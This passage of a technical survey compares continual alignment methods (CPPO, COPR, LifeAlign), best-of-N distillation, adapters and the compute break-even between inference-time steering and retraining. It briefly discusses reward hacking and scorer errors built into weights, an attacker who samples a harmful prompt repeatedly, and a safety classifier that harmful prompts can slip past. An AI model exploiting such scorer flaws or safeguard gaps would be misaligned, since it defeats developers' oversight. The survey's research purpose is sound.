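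Researchers measure retention by testing the model on each earlier task right after it learns that task, and again after it learns the last one. The average change in score is called backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. A model that never learned a task well has little to forget, so backward transfer is hard to interpret without the final scores.

### Three methods

CPPO, from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. It adds the second part of the loss to PPO and uses no replay, on the assumption that the old data are gone. This penalty is the squared change in the log-probability of each token in an answer. Comparing only the tokens the model wrote avoids storing probabilities for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

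CPPO gives every sampled answer two weights, one for learning and one for retention. If an answer is probable and earns a high reward, CPPO raises both weights. If it is probable but earns a low reward, or improbable but earns a high one, CPPO raises the learning weight and lowers the retention weight, because the old probability is wrong. If it is improbable and earns a low reward, CPPO lowers both. Finding the weights took about 8 seconds for every 400 seconds of generating answers with a small GPT-2 model, and the share was smaller for a larger model.

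Zhang and colleagues trained models on summaries of posts from a relationship forum, then on summaries of posts from 28 other categories, and scored the results with a larger reward model. After the second stage, the score on relationship posts had fallen by 0.08 with ordinary PPO but had risen by 0.16 with CPPO. CPPO also scored higher overall than iterated RLHF, 3.21 to 2.67. But it already led by 3.18 to 2.63 after the first stage, before there was an earlier stage to forget, so most of the lead came from better learning. On word overlap with human summaries, CPPO scored lower than iterated RLHF, 0.179 to 0.200.

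COPR does not use reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it takes a list of ranked answers and computes each answer's target share of the list's total probability. It multiplies the previous model's probability for each answer by the exponential of β times a score based on rank, then rescales within the list. Z(x) cancels, as in DPO, but the target is finite. Suppose the list contains B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. With β = 1, B's share should rise from 75% to 89% and stop there, whereas DPO would keep pushing it towards 100%. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the actual and target shares. Every answer in the list counts equally, so a good answer the model rarely gives still affects the update.

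To preserve earlier behaviour, COPR stores 5% of the old data with their target shares. At the start of each update, it measures the model's distance from those targets and sets that distance as a limit. Whenever the distance exceeds the limit during training, COPR increases the multiplier on the old objective. This combines the second and third parts of the general loss.

In the published test, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise posts, then to complete film reviews positively. On a scale from 0 to 1, COPR's score on the earlier tasks fell by 0.019, compared with 0.024 for DPO with replay and 0.056 for COPR without its limits. Another replay method lost only 0.011, but its final average was 0.725, below COPR's 0.778. In an earlier preprint, *COPR* (2024), forgetting ranged from 0.006 to 0.049 depending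 on the order of the tasks, and storing 1% of the old data instead of 10% roughly doubled it, from 0.019 to 0.041.

LifeAlign, the most recent of the three, protects earlier behaviour partly through the loss and partly by editing the weight update afterwards. It multiplies the DPO loss by (1 − σ(gap))², where the gap is the right answer's lead over the wrong one. This factor is small for comparisons the model already gets right. A comparison with the wrong answer ahead by two points keeps 78% of its DPO loss, while one with the right answer ahead by two points keeps 1.4%. A tied comparison keeps 25%, although Li and colleagues describe the loss there as nearly identical to DPO's. Training mixes new comparisons with a store of old ones.

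LifeAlign edits the update in three steps. It first removes the weakest directions, keeping enough of the others to account for 90% of the update's squared size. It then splits what remains into a part that some combination of previous updates could have produced and a part that is new. Finally, it halves the first part, keeps the second whole and adds both to the weights.

Li and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using six datasets in sequence: general instructions, comparisons with human experts, harmlessness, helpfulness, a second safety dataset and truthfulness. Another language model graded the answers. By the end, scores on earlier tasks had risen by an average of 1.3 points out of 100 with LifeAlign and fallen by 6.7 with plain replay. Most of the benefit came from editing the updates. On a Mistral model, scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points with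 LifeAlign.

### How the methods fared in later tests

The table gives final average scores, which are comparable only within a row. "Everything at once" means iterated RLHF in the first three rows and joint training on all six datasets in the last.

| Sequence | CPPO | DPO with replay | Newer method | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, two groups of forums (*CPPO*, 2024) | 3.21 | – | – | 2.67 |
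| Questions, summaries, film reviews (*COPR*, 2025) | 0.742 | 0.758 | COPR: 0.778 | 0.786 |
| Answers from 18 subject areas (*COPR*, 2025) | 0.890 | 0.858 | COPR: 0.877 | 0.879 |
| Six datasets (*LifeAlign*, 2025) | 46.1 | 49.1 | LifeAlign: 57.4 | 57.0 |

CPPO's early result held up only when the task stayed the same and the subject changed. Even then, its lead over iterated RLHF was well within the variation between runs. When the tasks themselves differed, CPPO did worse than DPO with simple replay. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which has to keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. CPPO and COPR share a lead author, so the retest by Li and colleagues is more independent than the one in the COPR paper. However, Li and colleagues used their own reimplementation of CPPO and gave the replay method old data that CPPO does not use. They did not retest COPR.

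The newer methods performed almost as well as training on everything at once, so a developer may be able to update a model repeatedly without starting over each time. But the tests were small, and none of them updated a model with more than 8 billion parameters or went beyond six rounds. Averages can also hide losses on individual objectives. LifeAlign scored 46.5 on helpfulness, while a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 55.1.

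The methods also need extra resources. CPPO adds little time and somewhat more memory. COPR needs ranked answers and a store of old ones. LifeAlign needs such a store too, plus a copy of every past update. For each dataset, it ran a supervised stage and then a DPO stage, each with three passes through the data. Li and colleagues list better computational efficiency and, for privacy, a version without stored data as future work.

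### Objectives that conflict

All three methods are designed to satisfy the sum of all objectives so far. This makes sense when a developer adds a task, but not when it wants to drop an old objective.

None of the tests covered that case. A good summary of a relationship post has much in common with a good summary of any other post, and a model can answer questions harmlessly and also write cheerful film reviews. LifeAlign's sequence came nearest to a conflict when helpfulness followed harmlessness, since a refusal may satisfy one and fail the other. Even so, it never reversed an earlier preference on the same prompts. (*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines whether the damage from sequential DPO depends on how the objectives relate.)

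The formulas suggest that replaying old comparisons alongside new ones would weaken retraining when a preference has reversed. Suppose people used to prefer answer B to answer C and now prefer C. With equal numbers of old and new comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model has the same preference between B and C as its base model. With five old comparisons for every hundred new ones, the loss is lowest when the implied preference for C is 95%. Replay on that scale does limited harm, but the developer would do better to find and delete the outdated comparisons.

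LifeAlign's editing step could be a bigger obstacle. An update that exactly undid an earlier one would lie entirely within the directions of past updates, so LifeAlign would halve it and leave half of the old change in place. CPPO looks better suited to a reversal, because it loosens its constraint on any answer that the new reward model scores badly. But it also protects the reward model against forgetting, which could preserve the old preference in that model.

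Going back to the original base model avoids these problems, as in the three-answer example. But it requires full retraining on only the preferences still in force, and continual alignment was meant to make full retraining unnecessary.

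## The case for steering first and retraining later

A developer that expects its objective to keep changing can delay retraining and steer the existing model as soon as a new scorer or rule is ready. It can then study the results and adjust the scorer or the steering strength. Once the objective stops changing, it can train the behaviour into the weights. When a version of GPT-4o flattered users in April 2025, OpenAI likewise took the quicker measure first, editing the system prompt before withdrawing that version.

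Steering helps with later retraining because it produces training data. Lambert points out that best-of-N and rejection sampling, a training method, both begin by generating several answers and scoring them. In rejection sampling, the developer then trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial, describes a more general version in which the steered model is the teacher and the model being trained is the student. Repeating the process gradually improves the student. The teacher doesn't need a reward, since PolicyAlign distils a written rule instead.

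Speed is one reason to move on to retraining. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live voice system that could not use best-of-N directly, because it would have to finish and score every draft before it could start speaking. The developers instead score the model's turns in real conversations and pick out the worst. They have the same model write alternatives to those turns, then train it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates.

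### What a distilled model should reproduce

Best-of-N distillation trains a model to give in one draft what best-of-N would have chosen from N. The target distribution has an exact formula. Let Q(y) be the probability that a random answer from the base model scores no higher than y. All N drafts score no higher than y with probability Q(y)^N. Subtracting the probability that they all score strictly lower leaves the probability that y itself wins. If no two answers have the same score,

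t_N(y|x) = Q(y)^N − (Q(y) − p(y|x))^N.

In the three-answer example, with N = 4 and the old reward, this gives C the same probability as before, 0.34. Any particular long answer is very improbable, and the formula then simplifies to

t_N(y|x) ≈ N · Q(y)^(N−1) · p(y|x).

With N = 8, the best answer becomes eight times as probable, and a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as probable. Answers above roughly the 74th percentile become more probable.

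Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) observe in *BOND* that this is a tilted distribution in which the reward is log Q(y) and β is N − 1. As in best-of-N itself, only the ranking of answers matters. The logarithm also makes the target much better at avoiding bad answers than at finding excellent ones, because moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

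Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, calculate that an answer from best-of-N beats one from the base model with probability N/(N + 1), at a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 8, the win rate is 89% at 1.2 nats. They prove that no other distribution with the same KL divergence can improve on this win rate by more than about one percentage point. An answer wins here if the scorer rates it higher, so the proof doesn't show whether people would agree.

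### How to train towards it

Gui and colleagues found that the obvious method, collecting the winning drafts and training the model to reproduce them, improved only marginally on the base model. They attribute this to inefficient use of data, since the method discards every losing draft.

Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst draft. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

−α·log q(w|x) + (1 − α)·( log[ q(w|x)/q(l|x) ] − log[ p(w|x)/p(l|x) ] − c )²,

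with c = (N − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)).

The constant c is the average amount by which best-of-N raises the log-odds of the best draft over the worst, about 18 for N = 8. It gives training a finite target, which DPO lacks. The first term is still necessary because without it the model can widen the gap by making both answers less probable. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

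In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) use PPO to train a model q to imitate the best-of-N distribution t_N by minimising KL(q‖t_N). Before training, they sample answers from the base model to estimate Q, which measures how highly an answer ranks among the base model's answers to the same prompt. N is just a number in the formula, so increasing it requires no extra samples. In their test with N = 10, sampling 32 answers per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU and gave results competitive with those from larger samples.

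BOND combines supervised training on the best sampled answers with a reinforcement learning term, and repeats the process in small steps. Choosing the better of two best-of-2 answers is the same as best-of-4, so ten rounds of distilling best-of-2 aim at best-of-1,024. At each step, the program draws two answers from an anchor, a slow-moving average of the model's recent weights, and trains the model on the better one. It also draws one answer from the model itself and penalises that answer if it scores below both of the others. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round makes the model only as good as best-of-N sampling from the starting model. In BOND's tests, the reward levelled off with a single round but kept rising with repeated rounds. Google used this repeated version to train its Gemma 1.1 models, and *Faster WIND* (2024) later proposed a way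 to speed up repeated distillation.

### How much of the gain one draft recovers

Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with N = 8. A single draft from it beat the base model about 85% of the time, while the theoretical rate for best-of-8 is 89%. The base model would beat itself half the time, so one draft recovered roughly nine-tenths of best-of-8's gain. DPO and a related method reached similar win rates only with much greater side effects, including answers nearly twice as long. However, the same scorer was used to rank the training drafts and evaluate the results, which probably inflates the win rates of every method trained on its rankings.

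Amini and colleagues set a harder test, with N = 100 and a larger, separate reward model as judge. Best-of-N scored higher than every trained model, and their distilled model came closest. In one printed example, the base model's summary scored 3.08, PPO's 4.59, the distilled model's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18, so distillation recovered about 60% of best-of-100's gain over the base model. This is weak evidence because it is only one example, but a single draft from a distilled model may well recover a smaller share of the gain as N grows.

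### Training a model that will still be steered

Some developers will want to keep choosing among drafts after retraining, and distillation is not the best preparation for that. Suppose one model always gives an answer at the 70th percentile of the base model's answers. Another gives an answer at the 95th percentile 40% of the time and at the 20th percentile otherwise. With single drafts, the first averages 70 and the second 50. With best-of-4, the first still averages 70, but the second averages 85, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of its four drafts is at the 95th percentile. Training on the average rank of a single draft would favour the first model, even though the second is better with best-of-4. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that, in practice, reinforcement learning typically improves single drafts at the expense of diversity, which lowers the chance that any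 of several drafts succeeds.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, put the selection step into the training objective. They maximise W(q) − (1/β)·KL(q‖p), where W(q) is the probability that the trained model's answer beats the base model's when both go through the same selection. They prove that the solution is still a tilted distribution, but with a transformed reward R:

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(β·R(x,y)), with R(x,y) = ∂W/∂q(y|x).

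R is the rate at which the final win rate changes as answer y becomes more probable. A merely decent answer has a low R under best-of-N, because a better draft will usually displace it. Unfortunately, R depends on q and q depends on R, and solving for both is infeasible with a real language model. Their practical version approximates R in three steps:

1. For each training prompt, draw 100 answers from the base model. Replace every reward with u, the share of those 100 answers that it beats.
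2. Transform u to suit the selection step. For best-of-4, they use exp(10u).
3. Run ordinary RLHF on the transformed reward.

Under exp(10u), a draft that moves from the 50th percentile to the 90th gains about 8,000 points, and moving from the 90th to the top adds another 14,000. Training therefore concentrates on producing an occasional excellent draft. Best-of-N distillation does nearly the reverse, because its logarithm mostly penalizes bad drafts. In simulations of best-of-4, exp(10u) did better than both the logarithm and the untransformed rank. So a developer should decide before retraining whether it will keep selecting among drafts afterwards.

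The developer can also keep the transformation, exp(10u), when the objective changes, although a new reward model requires new ranks and another training run. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for selection steps that depend only on rank, a transformation's performance doesn't depend on the reward model or the base model, provided that each possible answer is very improbable.

They tested the method on PaLM 2, an older Google model, against ordinary PPO, BOND, BoNBoN and a relative of DPO. With best-of-4, it raised the win rate over the best of these by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. They also trained for the opposite case, in which an attacker tries a harmful prompt N times and keeps the worst answer, and gained up to 5%. The reported range of 3–8% therefore reflects the best cases across tasks. A larger model judged the answers, and it agrees with people on only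 76–78% of comparisons, so the smallest gains are uncertain.

InfAlign's practical version handles one reward at a time. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a model that developers will steer towards several conflicting rewards. In the paper's example, answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with one reward, 1 − y², highest at 0 and the other, 1 − (1 − y)², highest at 1. A model trained on the average of the two always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on both. Drawing more drafts can't help, since they are all the same. If the developer will use best-of-2, the ideal model spreads its answers evenly over the scale, and choosing the better draft for either reward scores 0.83 on average. With more drafts, the ideal model puts more of its answers near the two ends. This looks like a good way to prepare for objectives that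 alternate, though the developer has to know the rewards before training.

### Adapters with adjustable strength

One option between steering and full retraining is to train a small added module whose strength stays adjustable. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* covers this method and the later step of making a chosen strength permanent.

The adjustable version adds a copy of the model's bottom layer, initialized to pass its input through unchanged, and trains only this copy. For each token, the program computes next-token scores with and without the new layer, then mixes the two sets using a weight w, as in decoding-time realignment.

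On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, training the layer with DPO took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the whole model. With the layer at w = 1, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, was 45.1%, close to the fully retrained model's 45.5%. At w = 2 it reached 50.3%. But the score for second replies in a conversation fell from 7.01 out of 10 before alignment to 6.70 at w = 1 and 5.58 at w = 2. The paper attributes this to training data that contained only single exchanges. A developer who tested only first replies would have raised w and made second replies worse. Running both streams also doubles the memory needed for earlier tokens and slows the model down.

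To make a strength permanent, the same paper distils the mixture into one model. The base was a small reasoning model, and its aligned version took 3,800 GPU-hours to train. Training a model to match a mixture with w = 1.5 took 200 steps. The result equalled or beat the aligned model on three mathematics tests and used 37% fewer tokens than the base model. A more aggressive version used 55% fewer tokens and roughly kept the base model's accuracy, but not the aligned model's. One more round halved its score on one of the tests.

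*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters that read the base model's internal states without altering them, so the base model runs only once. One adapter classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is unsafe, a second adapter changes the next-token scores; otherwise, the base model answers alone.

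Researchers at Apple tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without explicit safety training. In the table, MT-Bench and MMLU measure general ability, StrongREJECT measures harmful compliance, and JailbreakBench measures safety.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench (higher is safer) | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 | – |
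| Retrained with LoRA | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 | None |
| Small adapters | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 | Under 2% |
| Copy of the last two layers, plus classifier | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 | Under 8% |

The small adapters matched retraining for safety on StrongREJECT and beat it on JailbreakBench, with less damage to the model's general ability. Much of this improvement depends on the classifier. When the small alignment adapter ran on every prompt, its best setting cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score. The design's weakness is that a harmful prompt the classifier misses reaches a model with no safety training.

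### Two systems, and mistakes made permanent

Steering first gives the developer more to maintain and test. Krishna and colleagues concede that their better adapters take extra engineering, and they never combined more than two. They argue that a developer can improve or replace a faulty classifier without changing anything else. Distillation eventually removes the extra parts, and the savings cover the cost of training if the model then gives enough answers. But the distilled model only approximates the steered one, so it may fail tests that the steered model passed. The developer can at least compare the two, a check that ordinary retraining doesn't provide.

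A scorer that worked well for steering may also work poorly for retraining. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. RLHF learns from the gaps between scores, and a reward model can rank answers perfectly but score them too close together for RLHF to learn quickly. Training on ranks, as BOND and InfAlign do, should reduce this problem, because it spaces the answers evenly whatever their original scores.

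The more serious worry is that training will build the scorer's errors into the weights. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested best-of-N on school mathematics problems with three base models. As N grew, the average score kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer that chose a large N for its high score and distilled the results would have trained the model to reproduce the lower accuracy. The paper shows how to estimate, from answers already logged, how best-of-N would perform at different values of N. The steering stage can therefore serve as a trial before retraining, but only if the developer has a better measure of quality than the scorer.

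Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their rank-based reward is harder to exploit than an ordinary one, and Balashankar and colleagues report less reward hacking when they trained on ranks. But using ranks doesn't help when the scorer puts a bad answer first. Repeated distillation adds to the risk, because a few rounds of best-of-2 amount to a large N, and Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N leads to over-optimisation.

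Keeping the original weights is the surest protection against errors in the scorer. A developer that discovers an error can correct the scorer and distil again from the original model. The developer should also start from the original model when the objective changes, so that the new adjustment isn't added on top of the old one.

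## When repeated sampling costs more than retraining

When the objective changes, a developer using best-of-N only has to install a new scorer, so inference-time alignment is at first the "lightweight alternative" to costly reinforcement learning that Wang and colleagues describe. But the developer then pays for N drafts per answer instead of one, and with enough answers the total will exceed the cost of any training run.

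### The break-even number of answers

Retraining has a cost T for each change. It covers any extra training data, the sampled answers, the weight updates, pilot runs and evaluation. Best-of-N has a cost for each answer. Let g be the cost of generating one draft and s the cost of scoring it. Over M answers, best-of-N costs M·N·(g + s), while retraining costs T + M·g. The cost of a new reward model is the same either way, so it cancels. The two totals are equal at

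M* = T / ((N − 1)·g + N·s).

Suppose that retraining takes 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million GPU-seconds, and that a draft takes 1 GPU-second to generate and 0.1 to score. With N = 16, each steered answer takes an extra 16.6 GPU-seconds (15 for the additional drafts and 1.6 for scoring), so retraining uses less compute overall after about 217,000 answers. With N = 4, each answer takes an extra 3.4 GPU-seconds, and retraining uses less compute after about 1.06 million answers. The table shows how long a service would take to reach those numbers.

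| Answers per day | Time to break even, N = 4 | Time to break even, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 106 days | 22 days |
| 100,000 | 11 days | 2 days |
| 1,000,000 | 25 hours | 5 hours |

OpenAI has been revising its Model Spec about every three months. For a developer that changes its objective that often, retraining is cheaper than best-of-16 once it serves more than roughly 2,400 answers a day, and cheaper than best-of-4 above roughly 11,800. If the objective changes weekly, the thresholds rise to 31,000 and 151,000. A small company's internal tool could easily stay below all of these, while a popular chatbot would be far above them.

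A developer rarely knows in advance how long an objective will last. One safe rule is to steer until the extra sampling has cost as much as a training run, and then retrain, for instance by distilling the steered answers. With this rule, the developer never spends more than twice what the best choice would have cost. If the objective changes before that point, steering was the cheaper choice. If it lasts longer, the developer has spent the cost of two training runs, when retraining at the start would have cost one.

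*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) calculates the same break-even from measured times for an image-generation model. One image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, and best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds including the scorer. At those speeds, retraining that takes 1,000 GPU-hours uses less total GPU time than best-of-16 after about 134,000 prompts. The actual training run took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles that number, but a newer method needs so much less training that it would break even after 36,000 prompts. The formula assumes equal quality, but people judged 76% of the retrained model's images correct, compared with 70% for best-of-16.

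### What a training run costs

Published figures for T differ by a factor of several thousand. According to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, repeating the reinforcement learning behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours, even on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the prices assumed above, best-of-16 would stay cheaper than that training for the first 15 million answers. But this is a poor guide to the cost of changing an objective, because the 8,000 training steps taught a model to reason at great length, and a developer with a new safety rule starts from a model that can already reason.

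Ordinary alignment runs use much less compute. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours for each reinforcement learning run on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A full cycle of safety training in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) took 232 to 240 GPU-hours. Training its safety scorer, which steering would also need, took 12 to 20. In a worked example for a 70-billion-parameter model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates 8,000 GPU-hours, or $9,600 at a discounted rental price.

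Training also takes time. In *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), a DPO run on a 27-billion-parameter model used 1,218 GPU-hours, plus 146 for pilot runs. The main run took more than six days on eight GPUs. If the objective changed every week, the retrained model would be almost out of date by the time it was ready, regardless of traffic.

Adapters make retraining even cheaper. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model in about 10 GPU-hours on a single H100. Best-of-16 costs more than that run after about 2,200 answers. The run hardly changed the model's accuracy, since its purpose was to compare costs, but other runs of 200 steps raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics and science problems from 50.5% to about 60%. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*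 (2026), adapter training with DPO took about 20 GPU-hours per run, including evaluation. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that adapters do about as well as full updates in reinforcement learning.

An adapter can slow down generation. Many servers store model weights at low precision, and merging a small update into them can lose the update to rounding, so the server computes the adapter separately. Tran and Yu measured the slowdown on one model answering one request at a time. With standard software, the adapter added 16% to the time per token at 16-bit precision and 43% at 4-bit. Their own software reduced the increase to between 9% and 14% on an H100. This is negligible compared with generating fifteen extra drafts, but it matters when the alternative is a guide that needs little computation.

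### Cheaper ways to steer

Best-of-N spends nearly all of its compute on generating candidates. In *DARC* (2026), which reranks candidates from an 8-billion-parameter model, generation took at least 96.5% of the total time. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) builds a scorer from the model's own internal states that needs orders of magnitude less compute than ordinary reward models. But even a scorer that needed no compute would only raise the break-even point with retraining at N = 16 from 217,000 answers to 240,000, so larger savings have to come from generating less text.

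The simplest way to reduce sampling costs is to stop once a draft is good enough. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes a method that uses the rewards so far to estimate whether another draft is worth its cost. The method matched best-of-N's reward with 15–35% fewer drafts. The same saving at N = 16 would raise the break-even point, where sampling costs as much as retraining, to between 258,000 and 345,000 answers.

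Early rejection abandons weak drafts before they are complete. In speculative rejection, the program scores the unfinished drafts at intervals, drops the lowest-scoring fraction and continues the rest. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this method speeds up best-of-N when N is large, for example above 1,000. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that early rejection reduced computation on reasoning problems by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy. If it reduced the computation for best-of-16 by the same factor, best-of-16 would break even with retraining at between about 310,000 and 3.8 million answers.

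However, rejecting drafts too early loses good ones. Bhatnagar paused all 16 images early, used the scorer to rank previews and finished only the best. The setting chosen in advance reduced computation to 31% of the full amount, but the share of correct images, as judged by two automatic checkers, fell from 58.8% to 51.5%. Waiting twice as long and finishing two images kept the full accuracy with 53% of the computation, although Bhatnagar picked that setting after seeing the test results. A developer would have to find the right stopping point again for each new scorer.

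Quamar and colleagues use the same compute as best-of-30 but sample more at the start of an answer. On school mathematics, this raised a Mistral model's win rate over its unsteered answers from 54% to 77%. It also helped in nearly every other test, which suggests that a developer could match best-of-30 with fewer samples.

Small draft models avoid most of the repeated sampling. Ordinary speculative sampling speeds up a large model by letting a small one propose several tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. The large model accepts each token with probability min(1, large model's probability / small model's probability), so the output follows the large model's distribution. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) align the small model with DPO but use its probability from before that alignment in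 the acceptance rule. Suppose both models originally gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.3, and alignment raised the small model's to 0.8. The ordinary rule would accept a proposed "Sorry" only 38% of the time. The new rule always accepts it, so the small model's alignment carries over to the answer.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this method took 10.7 seconds per answer, compared with 58.0 for best-of-10 and 6.5 for a plain answer. Its reward was 6.14, between the plain answer's 5.63 and best-of-10's 6.37. On two older models, it earned a higher reward than best-of-5 and was 2.9 and 5.1 times as fast. Its answers took 42–65% longer than plain ones. If GPU time rose by the same proportion, the extra time would equal a 1,000-hour training run after roughly 5.5 to 8.6 million answers. The developer must retrain the small model for each new objective, but the largest one here had only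 about half a billion parameters.

Guided decoding methods differ widely in how much they slow generation. If a method needs its own training, retraining the main model uses less total compute once the number of answers exceeds the difference in training compute divided by the extra compute per answer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1.8-billion-parameter one to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, and generation took about 1.1 times as long. If that meant 0.1 extra GPU-seconds per answer, and training the smaller model took 100 GPU-hours, retraining at 1,000 GPU-hours would use less compute only after about 32 million answers. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes in next-token scores from another model with a different vocabulary. Generation took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long by default, and about twice as long with a budget setting that kept about 80% of the safety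 benefit.

Customers who pay for each call to a closed model may be able to afford only one or two answers per request, which gives best-of-N few answers to choose from. In *Aligning LLMs on a Budget*, Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) choose among prompts before calling the large model. A small model rewrites the user's prompt in several ways, and cheap scorers predict from each version alone how well the large model's answer would meet the user's goals. Only the most promising versions go to the large model. They report better results than best-of-N with the same number of calls, even when only one or two calls are allowed. However, they treat the rewriting and scoring as free, which is reasonable only when the large model costs much more.

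### Waiting for the answer

A calculation in GPU-hours leaves out the time the user spends waiting. With enough spare capacity, a server can generate all N drafts in parallel, but the user still waits longer than for a single draft because, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) point out in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, a batch is finished only when its longest draft is. On a busy server, some drafts also have to queue. Drawing one draft at a time and stopping at a good one uses the least compute, but the user then has to wait for each draft in turn.

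Their compromise uses at most two batches. The program scores the first batch and records how long it took. It then estimates u, the share of the model's possible answers that the best draft beats. The expected improvement in u from n more drafts is

1 − u − (1 − uⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

If the best draft so far beats 80% of possible answers, four more drafts would raise that figure by 6.6 percentage points on average. At 95%, they would raise it by only half a point. The program draws a second batch if the expected gain outweighs the compute and the predicted wait combined. A slow first batch suggests that the second will also be slow, so the program accepts a weaker answer when the server is busy. In simulations, the method reached the same reward as best-of-N with less compute and waiting combined. It helped most when waiting times varied widely.

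### Agents that act in the world

An agent's answer is a run of actions, so each extra sample can take a lot of compute. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), training an agent to use simulated apps took about 2,690 GPU-hours and 259,200 practice runs, which averaged more than 40 turns each. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra runs per task, so after 17,280 tasks it would have used as many extra runs as training did. The true break-even point is somewhat higher because training also updates the weights, but it is probably well below the 217,000 in the earlier example.

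The delays are also longer. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computer tasks. The median successful run took 57 minutes to reach a solution, so sixteen runs of that length would take about 15 hours of agent time. A developer could run them in parallel, but each would need a separate copy of the environment.

Often the system an agent acts on can't be copied for each trial run. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, describe company systems that are too large or too private to duplicate. If one trial run deletes a file in the live system, the other runs can no longer read it, and choosing a different run afterwards doesn't bring it back. Sending an email or making a payment would raise the same problem. The researchers therefore have a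 second agent predict the result of each proposed action, using only queries that don't change the system. With GPT-5.4 making the predictions, the success rate on a set of airline customer-service tasks rose from 60% with one candidate run to 82% with 16. This makes resampling safer but adds to its cost, since every simulated action can require several queries and more model calls.

Choosing between individual actions takes less compute than choosing between whole runs. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes sampling several candidate actions at each step and executing only one. Its method, CATTS, takes a vote among the model's samples and uses extra compute only when the vote is divided. Nothing irreversible happens before the choice, but the selector has to evaluate each action before its consequences are known.

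A retrained agent takes one action per step in the live system, without generating candidates to compare. Reinforcement learning still needs many trial runs, but the developer can run them in a test environment and reset it after each one. If the test environment differs too much from the live system, the agent may learn behaviour that fails there, so retraining does not entirely remove the need for an accurate copy of the live system.

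## How close steering comes to a retrained model

Sampling can replace a training run only if the drafts include an answer worth returning. Suppose the base model gives an acceptable answer to some prompt with probability q. All N drafts miss with probability (1 − q)^N, so best-of-N has a good answer to choose with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each draft independently has probability q of being good, the chance that at least one of N = 1/q drafts is good is about 63% when q is small. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* gives a general rule that (1/q)·log(1/ε) drafts are enough to keep the chance of missing every good answer below ε. For a 5% chance of missing, that is about 3/q drafts.

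| Chance that one draft is good (q) | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 100 drafts | Drafts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.16% | 1% | about 30,000 |

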